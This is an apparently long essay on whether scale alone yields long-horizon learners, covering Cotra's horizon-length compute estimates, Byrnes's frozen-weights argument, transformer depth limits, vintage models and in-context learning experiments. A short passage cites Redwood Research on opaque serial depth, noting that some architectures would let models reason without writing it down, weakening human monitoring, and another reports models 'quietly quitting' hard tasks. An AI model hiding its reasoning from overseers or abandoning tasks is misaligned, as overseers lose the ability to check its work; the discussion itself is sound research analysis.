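Another reply is that some training must cover long spans, but most of it needn't. Suppose one sample in a million lasts a year and the others last a second. The average horizon is then about 33 seconds, and the run takes 33 times as much compute as one with no long samples. If 1% of samples last a year, the average is more than three and a half days. Cotra initially leaned towards thinking that 1% or 10% of the data would have to train long-horizon behaviour, especially the ability to learn complex skills over months or years, but she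 ended up very unsure. She also considered a model in which a fixed fraction of the data goes to skills with the shortest horizons, the same fraction of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that fraction is 80%, and 4.4 years if it is 20%.

OpenAI Five shows that a short average horizon can suffice for a task. Its training gave weight only to the next two minutes or so of a game that typically lasts about 20, and it beat human players largely through superb fast combat, with mediocre strategy over the whole game. That is enough to win at Dota, but it is a warning for anyone who wants a system that learns over months, because a model can score well on a mixture of tasks while remaining poor at the longest ones.

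Training on long samples takes time as well as compute, even if they are a small share of the total. If one in a million of 6.5 × 10¹⁴ samples lasted a year, there would still be 650 million year-long trials. Developers can run many trials at once, but they have to finish one batch before the next can benefit from it. Cotra told Filan that training on 100 million samples often needs only about 1,000 successive steps, with 100,000 samples in each. If every sample lasted a year, 1,000 steps would take 1,000 years at human speed. She therefore expected that developers would have to speed the model up enormously, and that people could be involved in only a tiny proportion of its experience. This is possible when the model is proving theorems or living in a simulated world, but not when it works in an office and has to wait until the next morning for colleagues to reply.

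The most important reply is that skills learned on short spans may carry over to long ones. In Cotra's example, a large model that trains on sums with more and more digits will probably learn the general rules and then add numbers of any length. Humans are some evidence for this idea, since they can work towards outcomes several generations away although natural selection tested their ancestors one generation at a time. Epoch's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* concludes that such transfer, together with training on gradually harder tasks, makes the simple formula overestimate the compute needed to learn long tasks. The feedback from running a company can take years, but someone learning to run one gets much of the useful feedback far sooner. In principle, a developer could split training into phases and apply the formula to each with its own horizon. Epoch doubts this would produce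 good forecasts, because horizon length is hard to measure and nobody knows how to divide a long task into the short ones that matter.

Transfer from day-long training to month-long work is most plausible when the month resembles 20 separate days. An agent that learns to check its results and record its mistakes during day-long tasks will probably do the same in week three. But learning over months also raises problems that don't arise in a single day. The agent's notes may grow until it can't find anything in them, or an early lesson may become wrong when the firm changes its procedures. Day-long training doesn't penalise the habits that lead to these problems, so we have less reason to expect it to remove them.

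### Later progress and the forecast in retrospect

*Beyond The Last Horizon*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses Cotra's concept to explain why models did well on short tasks and badly on long ones. At the time, the best models could manage coding tasks of roughly 15 minutes to an hour. Developers train models mostly on next-token prediction and simple problems because these are quick and easy to grade, and a model can't practise a long project, such as founding a company, nearly as often. People have a lifetime of experience with longer projects, a head start from evolution, and an ability to learn from few examples. On this account, METR's time horizons grow as developers add longer tasks to training and make better use of data. The group also expects growth to accelerate, because planning, organisation and learning new skills are useful for projects of any length. It suggests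 that going from one second to one day takes more new skills than going from one year to 100,000 years.

This view depends on transfer, and the steep rise in METR's figures since then is consistent with it. The rise is only weak evidence, however, because a model can complete a long task with skills it already had. It also matters which tasks have become longer. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) predicts that by the end of the year models will succeed half the time at software engineering tasks that would take people years or even decades, provided the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas. This is compatible with Cotra's definition, since a task can take years while its tests show within minutes whether a change to the model helped. The remaining difficulty would be in work where reliable feedback comes only much later,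 and learning a job is partly like that.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, finds that Cotra predicted the growth in spending and the fall in hardware prices fairly well but put human-level AI in the 2050s mainly because she underestimated algorithmic progress. Forecasters like her had expected effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. An increase of 7.5 orders of magnitude takes about seven years at the faster rate and thirteen and a half at the slower one, which helps explain why the choice of horizon made little difference to her date. This conversion works only if better algorithms and more chips help with long trials as much as they have with text prediction, and neither can shorten the time a trial spends waiting for an office to reply.

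The retrospective also says that METR's results rule out a horizon of seconds, because models can already do tasks of that length and are not yet human-level. This confuses the task time horizon with the effective horizon length. A model could train almost entirely on second-long signals and still work for hours. The retrospective argues against horizons of years because people can divide most projects into shorter pieces, and staff who stay less than a year still do valuable work. But those employees may spend months learning the job, so the example is weak evidence about whether a system needs to learn over months.

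Cotra's argument shows that training a long-horizon learner would take a very large amount of compute if the developer can judge the model only after months or years and has to do so for a substantial share of its training. Whether any other method would take less is an empirical question. Her 2022 update reported little evidence that models could acquire this kind of learning with much less compute than she had assumed. She wrote that such evidence would include a model that trained on a number of video games and then learned to play a new one decently with a few hours of experience. She had moved her forecasts earlier partly because she no longer thought the first transformative systems would need this kind of learning, since automating AI research might be enough.

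## Theoretical limits on learning with fixed weights

Even if a developer could afford all the training in Cotra's estimates, the finished model would have to learn with weights that no longer change. In a March 2026 online post, Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, argued that this can't work over long spans. A learner that improves for months does so by changing its own weights, and he thinks a network with frozen weights has no practical way to reproduce that improvement. Much of the debate that followed was about how a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, passes information from one token to the next.

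### A network that watches another network learn

Byrnes's examples of real learning are AlphaZero, the human brain, and the deep Q-network, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari games. Each has a procedure for choosing the next action and a rule for permanently changing its weights so that later actions turn out better. They can go from knowing almost nothing to expert skill, build new lessons on old ones, and discover strategies that nobody has shown them. Byrnes thinks people who discuss continual learning in language models often set a lower bar, because they worry about losing information rather than building new knowledge. He says no system of notes could give a 15-year-old what she would gain from 20 years of becoming an expert.

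He then imagines a deep Q-network that starts with random weights and learns the Atari game Breakout over a million rounds of updates. A developer trains a transformer on the whole history to predict each next move, much as a language model trains to predict the next token, then freezes its weights and lets it play. Byrnes says the transformer would not keep improving over the next ten million moves to the point of playing far better than the Q-network ever did in the training data, and in quite different ways.

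Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that considers every possible computer program and favours the simplest ones that fit the data, could imitate a deep Q-network as it learns. It would eventually find the network's own program, including its weight updates, and run it. But no real computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. Training a transformer searches only the computations that a transformer can perform with some setting of its weights, and settles on the closest match it finds. To match the real learner, a transformer with fixed weights would have to represent the Q-network's changing weights in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it reads, and update them as the learning rule does, millions of times. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find out where millions of learning steps lead is to run the learning algorithm itself, with code that changes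 actual weights, rather than imitate it.

He applies the same reasoning to people. A language model can imitate a man called Joe as he is today, and Joe after a month of studying introductory category theory, a branch of mathematics that the training text covers. Byrnes doubts that it can imitate the learning that takes Joe from one state to the other, at least in a way that would carry over to a field missing from the training text. In a later comment he extended the claim from imitation to meta-learning in general, including reinforcement learning, so it applies to both the loose and strict readings of scale alone. He doesn't rule out superintelligent language models, and he would count a system that kept retraining on its own output as a real learner, although he doubts that this would work.

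The Breakout case proves less than it seems to, because a transformer could learn well without copying deep Q-learning, which needs a huge number of small updates. A better method might need far fewer. One commenter also worried that ten years earlier the same argument would have seemed to rule out eight-hour programming tasks, which involve some learning about unfamiliar code. Byrnes replied that models don't need to learn anything new for these tasks. He argued that someone who had read two billion lines of code, which he equates with a century of reading day and night, could do them by recombining what she already knew. This makes his claim hard to test, since he can attribute almost any success to recombination unless the subject is certainly new to the model.

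### How information moves through a transformer

A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds information from earlier tokens to the vector, then uses its weights to transform the result. One trip through the stack is called a forward pass. After the last layer, the model gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

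To avoid repeating work, the software saves two vectors, a key and a value, in each layer for every token it has processed. When the model processes a later token, it uses the key to calculate how relevant the earlier token is, and takes information from the value. This key-value cache makes the model faster but doesn't change what it computes, because the same fixed weights would produce the same entries again.

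Within this process, information moves forward through the text and up through the layers. What layer 7 computes at the 12th token can affect layer 8 at the 72nd token, but it can never affect layer 4. At one step per layer, a conclusion in a 100-layer model can therefore depend on a chain of only about 100 steps. A longer context window lets the model process more text in parallel but doesn't lengthen this chain.

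This matters for learning because in gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights, each adjustment starts from the result of the previous one. One commenter pointed out that a single forward pass can therefore imitate only about as many adjustments as the model has layers, however long its input is. The commenter attributed this limit to the transformer rather than to imitation itself, and thought a network with the right kind of internal memory could in principle learn over long spans.

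Byrnes accepts that models can imitate a few such adjustments, citing von Oswald and colleagues (2022), but even this is uncertain. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) trained transformers on artificial problems in linear regression, or fitting a straight-line relationship to example points. In earlier work, transformers' answers had matched those of gradient descent or of least squares, the standard formula for such problems. On problems unlike those in training, however, Hill and colleagues' models failed to generalise as either method would. The experiment used a narrow synthetic task, but if the result also holds for large language models, the inner loop may depend more on the types of problem in its training than a general learning rule would.

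Complexity theorists express the depth limit in terms of circuits. A forward pass belongs to a class called TC⁰, which contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve when their gates can check whether enough of their inputs are on and the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input's length. If someone swaps two of five cups at a time, a person who keeps track can report the final order after 1,000 swaps. Most theorists believe that no fixed-depth circuits of this kind can do so for sequences of every length, though nobody has proved it.

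A transformer that can write down intermediate steps can avoid this problem by recording the order of the cups after every swap, so that each forward pass has to handle only one swap. With suitable weights and room for enough written steps, a transformer can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. Byrnes doesn't dispute this, but he considers it irrelevant in practice, because a model could emulate a computer step by step without understanding what the computer was doing. The mathematical result also doesn't establish whether training would find suitable weights.

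### A textbook in the context window

Byrnes proposes an experiment to show what he means by understanding. A developer would train a language model from scratch on text with every trace of linear algebra, and everything that builds on it, removed. The developer would then put one or more linear algebra textbooks in the model's context window and ask it hard questions that the books don't answer directly, or ask it to develop the subject further. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model would fail.

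Byrnes's reason is that the concepts of linear algebra depend on one another. A typical sentence in a linear algebra book connects matrices with row operations, or eigenvectors with determinants, and means nothing to a reader who knows neither. The model has one forward pass to make enough sense of the book to write a useful first token. For the second token, it starts again with the same weights, so the book is as obscure as before. Byrnes says the model sees everything "with fresh eyes" each time, including its own notes.

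A human student with the same books would make slow progress for weeks or months. Eventually, a sentence that had been gibberish would describe things she had begun to understand, because her brain had changed. Her notes would help her then, but they would have been of little use to her on the first day. Byrnes adds that the notes Arthur Cayley made while inventing the matrix in the nineteenth century wouldn't help the model either. This is a stronger claim than saying that training text leaves out how people learn, because it means that even a complete record of the learning would only give the model more text to read.

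Byrnes also offers indirect evidence. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, which would make sense if models could use concepts well only after training on them. People doing very original work report that models fall back on familiar ideas, and models have more trouble with unusual private codebases than with standard ones. But these impressions date from early 2026 or before, and each has other possible explanations. A model could struggle with a private codebase because it failed to find the relevant file. A company would buy data even if in-context learning worked well, because training a model on a subject once is cheaper than having it study the subject separately for each of a million users.

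### Writing as a way around the depth limit

The main reply came from a commenter whom another participant calls Alex. He agreed that current models are bad at this kind of learning and would fail the linear algebra test, but thought continued scaling could plausibly change that. A model can write down a result from its last layer, which makes it available to the first layer at the next token. Once the model has formed the concept of a matrix, for example, it can write a good explanation of it. The early layers process the explanation, and the cache then holds a compact representation of the concept that later tokens can use.

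Byrnes answered that the explanation only makes the textbook longer. The textbooks presumably already explain that a matrix represents a transformation, and a model that can't understand this in one pass won't understand it better after writing it down. He believes no text could explain eigenvectors in one pass to a model that had never encountered linear algebra.

Alex thought that such a text might well exist for a model of the near future. Reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, for example by choosing analogies it processes easily. It could write several versions, checking whether each one helped before trying another. He expected this to be messy and inefficient, but pointed out that people also needed much effort to develop linear algebra. He also doubted that automating AI research would require learning on that scale, because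 the field's basic concepts are already in the training text. He wasn't sure, though, that pretraining would produce the necessary circuitry, and he allowed that developers might need a purpose-built learning method first.

Whether writing helps depends on how much work it takes to use an idea once it is on the page. In long multiplication, a written partial product is a number, which the model can already use. A new concept is harder, because the model can't use the word "eigenvector" until it has worked through the definition. One participant who sided with Byrnes described the task as squeezing human learning into ten sequential steps of concept formation. If each step takes ten layers, a 100-layer model could complete ten steps in a single pass, enough to understand a concept that rests on a chain of nine others. It could process hundreds of unrelated concepts at the same time, so the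 limit would apply to how deeply the ideas build on one another, not to the length of the book.

For linear algebra, this limit may not be severe. A reader who knows arithmetic can get to eigenvectors through perhaps half a dozen definitions, and there are shortcuts. For example, an eigenvector can be described as an arrow that a transformation stretches or shrinks without turning it off its line, which makes sense to someone who has never seen a determinant. A field with 30 levels of new ideas would be a greater problem unless the model could find many such shortcuts. Byrnes could still reply that a neat definition doesn't give anyone the fluency to do research. The disagreement is therefore partly about how far a good explanation can reduce the work of using an unfamiliar idea, which is an empirical question.

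Some participants took positions between the two. One said he had long argued that in-context learning alone would not be enough, but that this view had made his predictions worse. He now leaned towards expecting occasional further training on a model's own reasoning to suffice. The commenter mishka pointed to new methods that change weights quickly. Another commenter, glazgogabgolab, cited work related to algorithm distillation, in which a model trains on records of another system's learning. Byrnes thought that work failed to separate learning how to learn from copying what the other system had discovered.

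*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* presents a milder version of the same disagreement. It suggests that in-context learning probably adapts and recombines representations the model already has, but also notes that engineers built aeroplanes without flapping wings. The analogy shows that the brain's way of learning need not be the only one, but it does not show that retrieval and large context windows are an adequate substitute.

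### How much a written token can carry

A model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 tokens can perform up to 100,000 steps in sequence, because the last layer's result at each token can affect the first layer at the next token. Only tokens that the model writes lengthen this sequence. Reading a million words of company email in one go takes the same number of sequential steps as reading one word, because the emails contain none of the model's own conclusions.

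However, each written token passes little information to the next step. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most log₂(100,000) bits, or about 17. The vector used to make that choice might consist of 10,000 16-bit numbers, or 160,000 bits, so the token can convey only about a ten-thousandth as much information as the vector could hold. Even 1,000 tokens can convey at most about 2 kilobytes.

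Some kinds of learning need little memory. Five cups can stand in 120 orders, so one token can record the current order. In the debate over Byrnes's post, a commenter reported an informal experiment with a small recurrent network, which carries an internal memory from step to step. The network was trained to imitate a standard strategy for choosing among slot machines over 50 rounds, and it went on learning successfully until the 100th. That strategy only needs to remember how often it has tried each machine and how much each has paid on average. The experiment is a small counterexample to the claim that frozen networks can't imitate a learner beyond the span of their training, but a job requires remembering far more than a few averages.

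The Breakout player is a much harder case. Suppose it has a million weights of 16 bits each, and every update takes ten sequential steps. The million updates then take ten million steps, and a 100-layer transformer could perform that many by writing 100,000 tokens. But it would need almost a million tokens to write out the player's weights once. Writing them out after every update would take about a trillion. Copying the learner this way is infeasible, more because of the amount of information that would have to pass through the text than because of the number of steps.

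A worker's lessons can be much shorter than a list of weights. A programmer who discovers that her company's date routine mishandles leap years can record this in a dozen words. Months in a job may produce hundreds of such lessons, and 17 bits per token is ample for them. Other skills are hard to write down. A strong chess player can't make a beginner strong by handing over her notes, because much of what she knows lies in how she sees a position. The token bottleneck therefore rules out some ways of learning from experience with frozen weights, but it leaves open how much of what people learn at work can be written down.

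Epoch AI estimates that a raw record of eight months of computer use would take up 10 billion tokens, but that about 40 million might cover several months of work if text and audio were enough. By the calculation above, 40 million tokens contain at most about 83 megabytes, which is easy to store. It is harder for the model to draw a usable conclusion from the record without repeating the same reasoning every time. To do that, it has to write good summaries and find them again.

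The figure of 100,000 steps is also only a maximum, and nothing in the architecture ensures that a trained model uses the steps well. Petty (2026) studied tasks that models had to solve from a specification in the context window, with no examples or extra training. As such tasks become more complex, a model has to combine more information over more steps that depend on one another. On the hard ones, the paper reports that models give up early, which it calls "quiet quitting", and a model that does this gains nothing from the steps it has left. This is a failure of training or effort, so more reinforcement learning might reduce it, although it couldn't change the number of layers.

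### Cached representations and recurrent designs

Alex also argued that weights and cached vectors aren't different in principle when the model computes its next token, because both are stored numbers that affect the result. If the cache can hold a good representation of a new idea, it may not matter that the weights don't change.

Work at Stanford provides evidence that the cache can hold quite a lot of information. A model normally creates the cache for a document by reading it once. Hazy Research's *Cartridges* (2025) describes making a much smaller cache by gradient descent, which adjusts the stored keys and values directly until the model predicts text well using them. The aim was to save memory when many users ask about the same document. This is relevant to Alex's argument because it shows that the cache can store useful learned information while the model's weights stay fixed.

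But gradient descent put the information there, and it can set the cache to any values, even in the first layer. When a model only reads, its first layer can store only what its fixed weights compute from the tokens themselves, and its second layer only a little more. By Byrnes's standard, training a cache counts as a weight update, because a program measures an error and permanently changes stored numbers to reduce it. Hazy Research has therefore shown that the cache has room for learned material, but whether a model can fill it equally well by reading and writing remains an open question.

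Another participant suggested changing the architecture so that the first layer could read the last layer's output for the previous token, replacing the 17-bit link with one that could carry a whole vector. The weights would stay fixed, but the participant's imagined optimist replied that they would then only need to encode a rule for learning, while the activations came to hold the understanding. Because this design would add a new mechanism, its success wouldn't be evidence for scale alone.

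It could also make a model harder to supervise. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* adapts a measure by Brown-Cohen and colleagues to estimate how much sequential thinking a model can do without putting it into words. Developers can currently learn something about a model's reasoning by reading what it writes, but Redwood Research warns that some architectural changes could greatly reduce how much they learn this way. The narrow link between tokens therefore helps people check what a model has learned on the job, because any long chain of reasoning has to pass through text they can read.

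### Models that have never seen the subject

Nobody had run Byrnes's linear algebra test when he described it. The nearest existing experiments use "vintage" language models, which are trained only on text from before a chosen date. Such a model can't have memorised later inventions if its training data contains no later text.

The most relevant model is talkie, which Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released in April 2026. It has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931 (Willison, 2026). The developers' report, *Introducing talkie*, describes a test in which such models wrote programs in Python, which appeared about 60 years after their training text ends. Each model saw some randomly chosen Python functions as examples and had 100 attempts at each problem. The developers compared each model's results with those of a "twin" with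 the same architecture that was trained on web text.

One problem that a vintage model solved contained a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet. The model had to write the decoding function, and it produced the same line of code with minus five in place of plus five. It had evidently connected the notation with the idea of reversing the shift, which is impressive for a system trained on no computer programs. But it could copy almost everything else, and the older text it was trained on already covered alphabets, codes and subtraction.

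*Talkie*, an AI-generated summary of the project, reports that the vintage models did far worse than their twins but improved steadily with scale. If this is accurate, it supports Alex's side a little, since Byrnes's argument gives no reason to expect steady improvement on unfamiliar concepts. But the improvement might come from better copying. The gap between the vintage models and their twins is equally hard to interpret, because the web-trained twins had already seen a lot of Python and did not need to learn it from the examples.

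The test also falls well short of the one Byrnes proposed. The Hugging Face model card for *talkie web 13b base hf*, a model from the same family, lists a context window no longer than GPT-3's, which would hold only a few textbook pages. The vintage models therefore could not have learned programming from a book and then built on it. Talkie is also unsuitable for the linear algebra version of the test, because mathematicians had been publishing on matrices for decades before 1931.

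An earlier cut-off would help with that, but it is hard to be certain that a model has no knowledge from after its cut-off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures a model's surprise at descriptions of dated events and tests its recall of 2,344 historical events. The paper acknowledges that a correct answer about a pre-1913 event might still come from a modern account that leaked into the training data. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), on a model of classical Chinese with an 1840 cut-off, uses annals compiled later to compare the surprise of models trained on older texts with that of modern models. Relative surprise rose for the later years, but it also rose for a model whose training collection included the annals, so the rise doesn't confirm the cut-off.

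Concepts are harder to check for than events because they don't have dates. A modern preface to an old book could explain an idea without mentioning anything recent, and an old text can contain part of an idea that historians credit to a later period. Chinese mathematicians were solving systems of linear equations by manipulating arrays of numbers some 2,000 years ago, so even a model trained only on Chinese text from before 1840 might have a useful head start in linear algebra. A developer who wanted a clean test would do better to filter out a subject and then search the remaining text for its methods as well as its vocabulary.

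To decide between Byrnes's and Alex's views, the experiment would need models of several sizes, each with a context window large enough for the books and trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length about other subjects. The questions should vary in how many new concepts build on one another. One copy of each model would keep its weights fixed and could write unlimited notes. The other would keep training on the same books and on exercises it had written from them. Comparing the two would show whether changing the weights helps when the source material is the same.

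Byrnes's explanation would have strong support if the fixed model failed once questions required more than a certain depth of new concepts, however much it wrote, while the copy with changing weights kept improving. The support would be stronger still if adding layers moved the point of failure and adding context did not. Alex's account would be the better one if the fixed model improved the more it wrote, and larger models closed the gap with the retrained copy even on the deepest questions. If both copies failed, the main obstacle would probably be that neither can learn enough from a few books, not that one has fixed weights.

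## Experiments on how in-context learning changes with scale

Researchers can measure how much a model with fixed weights gains from its context, at least over short spans. They give models of different sizes the same examples or text and compare how much each improves. The two best-known sets of results seem to conflict on whether larger models improve more.

### Accuracy with examples and loss along a text

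Brown and colleagues trained eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion weights. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, accuracy with only an instruction rose steadily with size, and accuracy with examples in the prompt rose faster. Additional examples also helped larger models more on a task that required removing random symbols from a word. But examples sometimes improved accuracy only modestly. The largest model answered 64.3% of the questions in a trivia test correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one, and 71.2% with the most the researchers gave it. Even with examples, it did poorly on some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one sentence follows from another.

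*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) used a different measure. The researchers ran models on ordinary text and recorded the loss at each token position. Their in-context learning score is the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. If a model makes good use of the tokens in between, its loss is lower at the 500th, so the score is negative, and its size shows how much the context helped.

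Early in training, the size of the score was below 0.15 nats, a unit of information. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, it jumped to roughly 0.4 nats and stayed there. A 0.4-nat fall in loss means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability. Surprisingly, the final value hardly depended on model size. A tiny model with two layers and a model with 13 billion weights both ended near 0.4, and computing the score from other positions in their 8,192-token windows made little difference. The larger models predicted better at every position, but most of their advantage arose in the first ten tokens. After that the gap stayed about the same, and even narrowed slightly in the middle of the text.

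Both results can be right. The score leaves out any gain before the 50th token, where larger models get their advantage. Brown and colleagues' accuracy figures include that early gain because they reflect the model's use of the whole prompt. Few-shot tasks are also a tiny part of ordinary text, so a model could get much better at them without a noticeable change in its average loss.

Accuracy can also hide or exaggerate a change in loss. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 20%, and examples reduce its loss by 0.4 nats. The probability rises to 30%, but a wrong answer may still be more likely. If a larger model starts at 40%, the same reduction raises the probability to 60%, and the model answers correctly. Olsson and colleagues add that the same reduction is probably harder to achieve when a model starts with a lower loss, although they still found the constant score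 strange.

If scale alone lengthened the learning horizon, larger models should keep benefiting from more context after smaller ones stop. The loss measurements show no sign of this over 8,192 tokens. But they use ordinary text, which isn't a series of related tasks with feedback. A reader who has understood the first page of a cookery book may have little left to learn from the tenth, so a better learner's advantage might not appear in these measurements.

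### Induction heads

Induction heads appeared at the same time as the jump in the score. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which take information from selected earlier tokens. An induction head is an attention head that works with another head in an earlier layer to complete a repeated sequence.

Suppose a text has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the model has just read "Mrs" again. The head in the earlier layer has already recorded in each token's vector which token came before it, so the vector for "Dursley" shows that it followed "Mrs". The induction head searches for a token that followed "Mrs", finds "Dursley" and raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next. This makes the prediction worse if the next word is actually "Potter". Olsson and colleagues found that, after the jump, the model was better at predicting repeated names in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*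 but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter".

Olsson and colleagues formally test for induction heads using repeated sequences of random tokens. They count a head as an induction head if it attends to the token that came after the current token's previous occurrence, and if its output makes that token more likely. Because the sequence is random, the model can't have memorised it in training, so it has picked up a new pairing from a single exposure, much as Harlow's monkeys did.

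The evidence that induction heads cause in-context learning is strong in small models. A one-layer model can't form them, because each one requires two attention heads in successive layers, and it never acquires much in-context learning. When the researchers changed the architecture so that one layer was enough, one-layer models did acquire it, and deeper models acquired it earlier. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated nearly all of their in-context learning. The researchers did not run this test on their largest models, where the evidence is mostly correlational. In those models, other kinds of head may form at the same time and account for more of the in-context learning.

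In the model with 13 billion weights, some induction heads could do more than copy. One matched words with their translations in an earlier sentence. Another matched lines containing the same types of word, in a task where those types determined the number after each line. At "January bird", it attended mainly to "April fish", also a month and an animal, rather than "grey bird". On a range of similar problems, about 65% of its attention went to the correct positions.

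An induction head finds a similar earlier case and repeats what followed. This is a useful form of learning, and a longer context provides more cases to draw on. But over a long career, a person must also combine hundreds of cases into a new understanding, which an induction head alone doesn't do.

### Bayesian inference and implicit gradient descent

Two other accounts describe what in-context learning computes, but not which heads do it. On the Bayesian account, a model learns during training how probable different tasks are, and the examples in the prompt update those probabilities. Suppose a model initially gives a certain rule a probability of 1%, and each example is ten times as likely under that rule as under the alternatives. After two examples the probability is about 50%, and after three it is 91%. This explains how a model can adapt so quickly, but it also implies that a model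 will adapt slowly, or never, to a kind of task to which training gave a probability near zero.

*When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which transformers trained on mixtures of task families approximate Bayesian inference for those mixtures. In these experiments, the researchers know exactly which tasks the model has seen. Nobody has a comparable list for a language model trained on the internet, so it is much harder to test whether such a model also approximates Bayesian inference.

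On the other account, implicit gradient descent, the model imitates a few adjustments to its weights as it reads the examples. Much of the evidence comes from linear regression, where the two accounts are hard to distinguish because a few steps of gradient descent starting from zero give an answer close to that of a Bayesian learner that expects small slopes. Hill and colleagues' models failed on unfamiliar regression problems, which fits the Bayesian account more easily because a Bayesian learner's answers depend on the problems it expects. Olsson and colleagues saw no evidence that their models had developed an internal optimisation algorithm.

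### Recognising a task or learning one

Examples can help a model that already knows how to do a task, because they make clear which task the user wants. The blog post *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* (nostalgebraist, 2021) argued that this might explain much of what Brown and colleagues had called meta-learning. A model can't learn French from 100 pairs of sentences, so if the pairs improve its translations, it must have known French already.

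The essay relies on experiments by another writer, janus, who looked at how GPT-3 failed at translation when given no examples. Often it produced a blank line or more French instead of attempting a translation. An average score makes such failures look like poor translation. Once the instruction was clear enough, more examples did not improve the results. In a comment on the essay, janus reported a similar effect when GPT-3 sorted lists of five numbers. It succeeded 28% of the time with an instruction in plain English, 50% with ten examples, and 76% with no examples but a prompt in the style of Python documentation. The best prompt contained no further information about how to sort. Janus still believed that GPT-3 was capable of some meta-learning, but thought the term was often misleading, especially for translation.

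In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) separated recognition from learning by changing the labels on the examples in classification tasks, such as deciding whether a review is favourable. In one condition they assigned the labels at random, so the examples showed what kind of task it was but gave no information about the right answers. A model could then succeed only by recognising a task it already knew. In another condition they replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols, so the model had to learn from the examples which symbol meant what. Performance with random labels improved little with larger models or more examples, while performance with arbitrary symbols improved with both.

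This is some of the best evidence that scale improves learning as well as recognition. However, the models had to learn only which symbol belonged to which category, and they probably knew the categories already. Byrnes doubts that a model with fixed weights can acquire a new concept, which is much harder than connecting a new label with a concept it already has.

### How nostalgebraist's doubt has fared

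Nostalgebraist accepted that more compute would keep lowering the loss, and that a model with a low enough loss would have most human abilities. But he doubted whether models would get smarter fast enough for this to matter. If the abilities people care about lie in the last tiny fraction of the loss, reaching them could take far more compute than anyone will ever have. He noted that GPT-3 with examples in its prompt did about as well on most tasks as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller, fine-tuned on each task. Either GPT-3 could do much more than prompting revealed, or the extra size had added very little.

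He expected larger models to make fewer mistakes but not to be smart in any way that GPT-3, or even GPT-2, wasn't. He also thought their abstract reasoning would achieve little. This has turned out to be a poor forecast of what language models would be able to do, given the growth in METR's time horizons on tasks that require a lot of reasoning about code.

In the draft, nostalgebraist argued that abilities nearly always improve gradually with scale. By the time he published it in November 2021, he no longer fully endorsed it. In a note, he acknowledged early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, in which some abilities improved suddenly at around 100 billion weights.

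His narrower doubt, about whether lower loss makes models better learners, is harder to settle. The constant score that Olsson and colleagues published a few months later supports it, but the results with arbitrary symbols count against it. Later progress can't settle it, because developers added reinforcement learning and longer context windows while the loss was falling, and any of the three changes could have made the models better at learning.

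### Hundreds or thousands of examples

Later models have room for far more examples than GPT-3 did. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) gave hundreds or thousands of examples to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that could read up to a million tokens. The model did better than with only a few examples on a wide range of tasks, including translation into languages with little text online. On some tasks, performance fell again after a certain number of examples, and the researchers could not fully explain why.

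They also tested whether enough examples could override what the model had learned in training. They took sentences from financial news and swapped the sentiment labels, so that each label stood for a different sentiment. With a few examples the model did much worse than with the normal labels, but with many it did nearly as well. A model that only recognised familiar tasks would have kept using the labels in their usual sense.

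*In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2025) found that in classification tasks with many possible labels, accuracy kept rising up to thousands of examples. To find out where the gains came from, the researchers had the model process the examples in small separate groups. While reading an example, the model could use only the others in its group, but it could consult all the examples when answering the question. This made little difference to accuracy as long as the groups weren't too small, so the gains didn't depend on interpreting each example in light of all the earlier ones. Most of the benefit seems to have come from having more examples to consult, which made it more likely that one would be similar to the question.

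The difference between recalling similar cases and building on earlier lessons matters for learning over months, because many jobs reward both. An accountant who has seen 2,000 invoices will often remember one like the invoice in front of her. She may also have worked out how the firm's suppliers operate, which changes what she notices in the next invoice. The experiments show that models benefit from a larger collection of cases. Models may also be able to build on earlier lessons, but the experiments are a poor test of this because doing so helps little when sorting sentences into categories.

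### What next-token prediction rewards

Pretraining can produce a long-horizon learner only if distant context makes the next token easier to predict. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) measures how much easier it becomes in TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

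Let Hₙ be the uncertainty about the next token that remains after the best possible use of the previous n tokens, and H∞ the uncertainty that no amount of context would remove. The researchers can't calculate Hₙ by counting what follows each passage, because most long passages occur only once. Instead they trained models on more and more text and used the loss that the models approached as an estimate. The results fit the rule

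Hₙ − H∞ ∝ n⁻ᵞ

with γ at about 0.325 for the stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia. Models with different architectures gave similar values, which suggests that γ describes the text and not the model.

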